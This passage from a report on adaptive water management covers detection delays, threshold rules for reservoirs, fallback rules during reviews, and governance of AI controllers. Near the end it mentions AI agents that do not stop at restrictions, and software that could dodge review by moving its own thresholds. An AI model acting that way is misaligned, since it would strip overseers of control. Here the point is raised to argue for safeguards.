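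Raso and colleagues argue that the choice of what to measure is mostly technical, but that the trigger value is partly political because false alarms and missed changes affect different people. On the Afsluitdijk, a false alarm would cost taxpayers money, while a missed change would put people behind the dam at risk. Raso and colleagues also conclude that if no trigger keeps both errors acceptably low, a fixed robust design may be better than an adaptive one. This limits the case for adaptive pathways, which can only work if someone can detect the change in time.

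### Signals that come too late

Planners can grade their signals instead of waiting for near certainty. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, suggest one possible scale. A signal is strong if a trend at least that clear would appear by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. It is moderate if that chance is between 5 and 15 per cent, and weak if it is between 15 and 25 per cent. The Dutch Delta Programme, their case study, had not yet set such cut-offs and counted any observed trend or change in frequency as a signal. A weak signal can justify research or preparation. Large investments usually need a strong one, but a weak signal that agrees with projections may be enough if the work will take 20 to 30 years.

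How soon a strong signal appears depends on what people measure. Haasnoot and colleagues simulated many versions of a future that was 4°C warmer by 2100. In half of them, the summer shortage of rain relative to evaporation showed a strong signal between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow showed one about ten years later.

Measures close to the cause of a change, such as global sea level, tend to give earlier warnings than measures of its effects, such as flood damage. But officials may find the effects more convincing, because their policies are meant to control them. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend watching both. They also count a signal as useful only if it connects with an institution able to act on it, a condition that a purely statistical test would not check for.

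The Delta Programme's Signal Group gave an early warning of faster sea-level rise, which led to more research but did not speed up any construction at the time. Some people involved doubted that the warning system added much, because the programme already reviewed its plans every six years.

In *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, Chen and Herman (2024) found much longer delays in California. They simulated eight reservoirs in the Sacramento–San Joaquin basin with fixed operating rules, under all 3,492 combinations of 97 climate projections and 36 land-use projections. For each year, they compared performance over the latest 30 years with performance in 1951–2000 and recorded whether it had become significantly worse.

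| Result by the end of the century | Water supply | Flooding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scenarios with no detection at any time | 14.6% | 65.1% |
| Scenarios with a detection still in force at the end | 73.2% | 12.9% |

The median first detection of a decline in water supply came in 2058. The worst declines tended to show up earlier, and the scenarios with no detection mostly ended with good supply. Changes in flooding were much harder to detect because great floods are so rare and irregular that random variation could hide a change or imitate one.

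The table's two rows also show roughly how many detections didn't last. About 35 per cent of scenarios had a flood detection at some point, but only about 13 per cent still had one at the end, so nearly two-thirds of flood detections reversed. About one in seven water supply detections reversed. A district that rebuilt its spillway at the first flood signal would often have been responding to a cluster of storms.

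Chen and Herman also trained a program to predict detections. It predicted fairly well whether a supply decline would be detected within a long period, but was less accurate about when. For floods, it missed many detections except at short notice. They note that people can act before the evidence is statistically significant. When the evidence will arrive late whatever people measure, it is better to make small, reversible changes on weak evidence and keep irreversible ones for stronger evidence or a scheduled review.

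### Thresholds that a program chooses

A search program can set the triggers, so people don't have to set them by hand. *Policy tree optimization for threshold-based water resources management over multiple timescales* (Herman and Giuliani, 2018) used one to design threshold rules for Folsom Reservoir in California. Each rule is a binary tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For example, the first question might be whether storage is above 600 units. If it is, the next question is whether a large inflow is on the way. If one is, the reservoir releases water for flood control, and if not, it meets normal demand. If storage is below 600 units, the reservoir cuts deliveries.

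The program generates decision trees, simulates them across many climate projections and keeps improving the best ones. It chooses which quantities the trees test and the threshold for each. Some of the candidate quantities were indicators of long-term climate shifts, so the same tree could handle both this week's flood and a gradual change in the river.

*Policy tree optimization for adaptive management of water resources systems* (Giuliani, 2017), an earlier conference abstract on the Folsom work, reported that the trees outperformed rules designed by dynamic programming and adapted well across a large set of climate projections. A board member who can't follow the search can still read the finished tree and ask why it cuts deliveries at 600 rather than 650.

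But these are all action thresholds, and the search can choose only among the actions its designers gave it. A program could in principle learn when to call for a review, but it would need a simulation of what reviewers would do and might discover. Even for ordinary adaptation, *Climate adaptation as a control problem* (Herman, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) concludes that uncertainty about the climate and human behaviour prevents anyone from identifying the optimal policy.

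Another approach drops the trigger and recalculates the rule on a fixed schedule. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* describes such a method for the Sacramento–San Joaquin basin, using a recent window of observations. A related study by Sunkara and Herman (2026), in UC Davis' *Papers*, tested recalculation intervals of 1 to 20 years and observation windows of 5 to 50 years.

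A longer window gives a steadier average but takes longer to register a lasting change. Suppose inflow suddenly drops by 20 per cent and stays at the lower level. Ten years later, a 50-year average still includes 40 years from before the drop, so it has fallen by only 4 per cent. A five-year average reflects the full drop, but with the yearly variation used earlier, its standard error would be about 13 per cent. Recalculating the rule every year from such a short window could make it follow the latest drought or wet spell.

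### Switching back and forth

When a reservoir's storage stays close to a trigger, a rule can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose restrictions apply below 7.2 maf and storage over six years is 7.3, 7.1, 7.4, 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6. The district would impose and lift restrictions twice. Farmers would have to change their plans each time, although storage never changed by more than 0.4 maf in a year.

Engineers deal with this by using different levels for switching on and off, as a thermostat does. If restrictions begin below 7.2 maf and end only above 8.0, the district imposes them once in those six years. But they then stay in force through some years when they might not have been necessary.

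Lake Powell's rules for 2027 and 2028 leave a gap between the thresholds for lowering and raising releases. The Bureau of Reclamation lowers the planned release if it expects the lake to drop below 3,510 feet, but raises it only if it expects the lake to end the water year above 3,565. Even then, it adds only half of the water above that level to the release, so an unusually optimistic forecast can't lead it to release all of that water at once.

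Rules need protection from repeated reviews. If every threshold crossing reopened the whole agreement, users would have little reason to invest in meeting it, and anyone who disliked the current rule could wait for the next dry year to try to change it. A minimum period between changes helps, as long as the automatic cuts continue during that period and a real emergency can override it.

### What an autonomous system should watch

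The criteria in the rest of this subsection are the author's synthesis of the evidence on triggers and learned controllers. They are not an official standard. An autonomous policy system should keep acting on its own when delay would be costly, the response is easy to reverse, and conditions are within the range in which people tested the rule. It should call for a review in any of these cases:

- The rule's own model gave the event a very low probability.
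- The automatic response has taken full effect and the problem is still growing.
- Conditions have moved outside the range covered by the tests.
- The next step would be irreversible, or would put a burden on people who never agreed to it.
- Something people value is getting worse although the system's score is not.

*Toward Joint Information Selection and Policy Learning in Water Resources Management* (Zaniolo, Giuliani and Herman, 2026) reports that most water infrastructure policies still use only storage and the season, and less often a streamflow forecast. These inputs may be enough to choose today's release, but they are poor evidence of whether the rule is still sound, because storage mixes the effects of weather, demand and past releases.

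For the water district, a short list of measures might look like this:

| What to watch | Automatic response | When to review the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Cut deliveries by a fixed share | Storage keeps falling for a year after the full cut |
| Yearly inflow against the forecast range | Use the updated forecast | Inflow falls outside the 90% range in four years out of ten |
| Lake level against the simulator's prediction | Check the gauges | The gap persists after the check |
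| Harm outside the reward, such as flood depth | Stay within fixed safety limits | The harm grows while the score holds steady |

The second review threshold has a known false-alarm rate. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the years are independent, inflow should fall outside the 90 per cent range about once in ten years. The chance of four or more misses in a given ten years would then be about 1.3 per cent. The district doesn't need to know why the forecasts have failed before it calls a review.

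A longer list of measures would catch more problems but also produce more false alarms. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues suggest choosing relevant, observable measures that together cover the important changes without being too numerous.

Someone also has to be responsible for each measurement. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* covers who should monitor what, when and for whom. The company that supplies the district's software shouldn't be the only one measuring how well it works. If the farms and the city can both see the data, neither has to rely on the other's account of why a review began.

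### The rule that runs during a review

Switching the software off can be unsafe. If a dam's gates stay in the same position overnight, a town could flood by morning. The system therefore needs a fallback rule that people have written and tested before the review begins and that ordinary equipment or human operators can run without the learned controller.

Lake Powell is again an example, though with people in charge. When the agency has to wait until April to decide the year's total release, it keeps releasing water in the meantime. It sets the monthly releases from October to April so that the lake should still be at 3,510 feet in March of the following year, and updates its projections every month. The delay lets the agency see how much snow has fallen, while the interim releases protect the dam.

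The district could use its hedged rule as the fallback. Compared with full delivery, hedging loses $15 million if flows match the record and gains $50 million if the river is severely dry. If crossing the threshold has raised the chance of a severely dry river to 47 per cent, and flows otherwise match the record, hedging for the year of the review is worth about $16 million more on average. Hedging is the better interim rule whenever that chance is above 23 per cent.

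A fallback for drought can be dangerous in a flood, so the district needs limits in both directions. It might hold back water when storage is low but always keep enough empty space for a storm. During the review, it should also avoid any step it can't reverse, such as pumping an aquifer so hard that its sediments compact.

A stop command has to cover orders that the software has already given. Otherwise, a planner that shuts down at midnight could leave behind an instruction to open a gate at three. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, states this requirement in its title. AI agents do not always stop when they meet a restriction, as Anthropic reported about its own models in October 2026. Enforcing the limits in a separate controller that the AI system can't alter would therefore be safer than putting them only in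 its instructions.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water. Its developer must design it so that people can override its decisions and halt it in a safe state. The organisation that uses it must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

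These duties may not cover every water controller. The Act describes safety components as systems that protect people, property or the infrastructure, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Software that only divides water between farms might fall outside that description, even if a bad decision would do great economic harm.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

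In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and gates. The guidance advises operators to keep AI systems under human oversight and include them in incident response plans. Neither the Act nor this guidance specifies the lake level at which a water district should reopen its release rule.

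### Who may change the rule, and what happens in a deadlock

Some learned controllers change too often for a public meeting on every change. The Danish gate controller, for example, learns a new strategy with each forecast, every six hours. A workable approach is to let the software adjust its strategy within fixed limits, but let only the board change the reward, the safety limits and the review thresholds. The software can propose changes to these, with evidence. If it could change the thresholds itself, it could avoid a review by moving them.

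The Colorado guidelines similarly separate operating a rule from changing it. The Secretary of the Interior must consult all seven states before making any substantive change to the guidelines. If anyone requests a change, the Secretary must invite the governors to look for a solution by mutual agreement. The agency can make the monthly adjustments without that process.

The trigger has to leave enough time for the review. In the earlier example, storage of 12 maf falling by 1.5 maf a year reaches the failure level in 5.3 years. Since the remedy takes four years, the review can last at most 1.3 years. A three-year review would have had to begin when storage was 14.5 maf. The talks over the Colorado's new rules lasted longer than three years without an agreement, so three years is a reasonable delay to plan for.

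Reviewers can miss a deadline, so the parties need to know in advance what will happen if they do. The Department of the Interior settles part of this for 2027 and 2028 by stating that a lack of agreement will not delay the Secretary's authority to run the reservoirs, with existing law filling the gaps. But the clause that requires consultation if Lake Mead's projected level falls below a certain point sets no deadline for the talks and specifies no further cut if they fail. The Secretary could still act, but users can't tell from that clause what the Secretary would do.

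The fallback also affects how hard people try to agree. If it gives the city all the water it wants, the city has no reason to finish the review. One default in the Colorado guidelines gives users a reason to settle. Some users earn credits for conserved water that they leave in Lake Mead and can use later. Unless the Lower Basin states reach an agreement, these users can't create new credits after 31 December 2026, though they can still draw on existing ones under the older rules.

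The district could do something similar by making its fallback slightly unwelcome to everyone and tightening it over time. Cuts might start at 10 per cent for both the farms and the city, and grow by 2 percentage points for every six months without a decision. If the board is still deadlocked after 16 months, an independent engineer could choose between the two best-supported proposals, subject to court review. This would be a poor way to decide how to share a river permanently, so the engineer's choice should expire after two years. In the meantime, the reservoir would have a tested rule that people would have to review on a set date.
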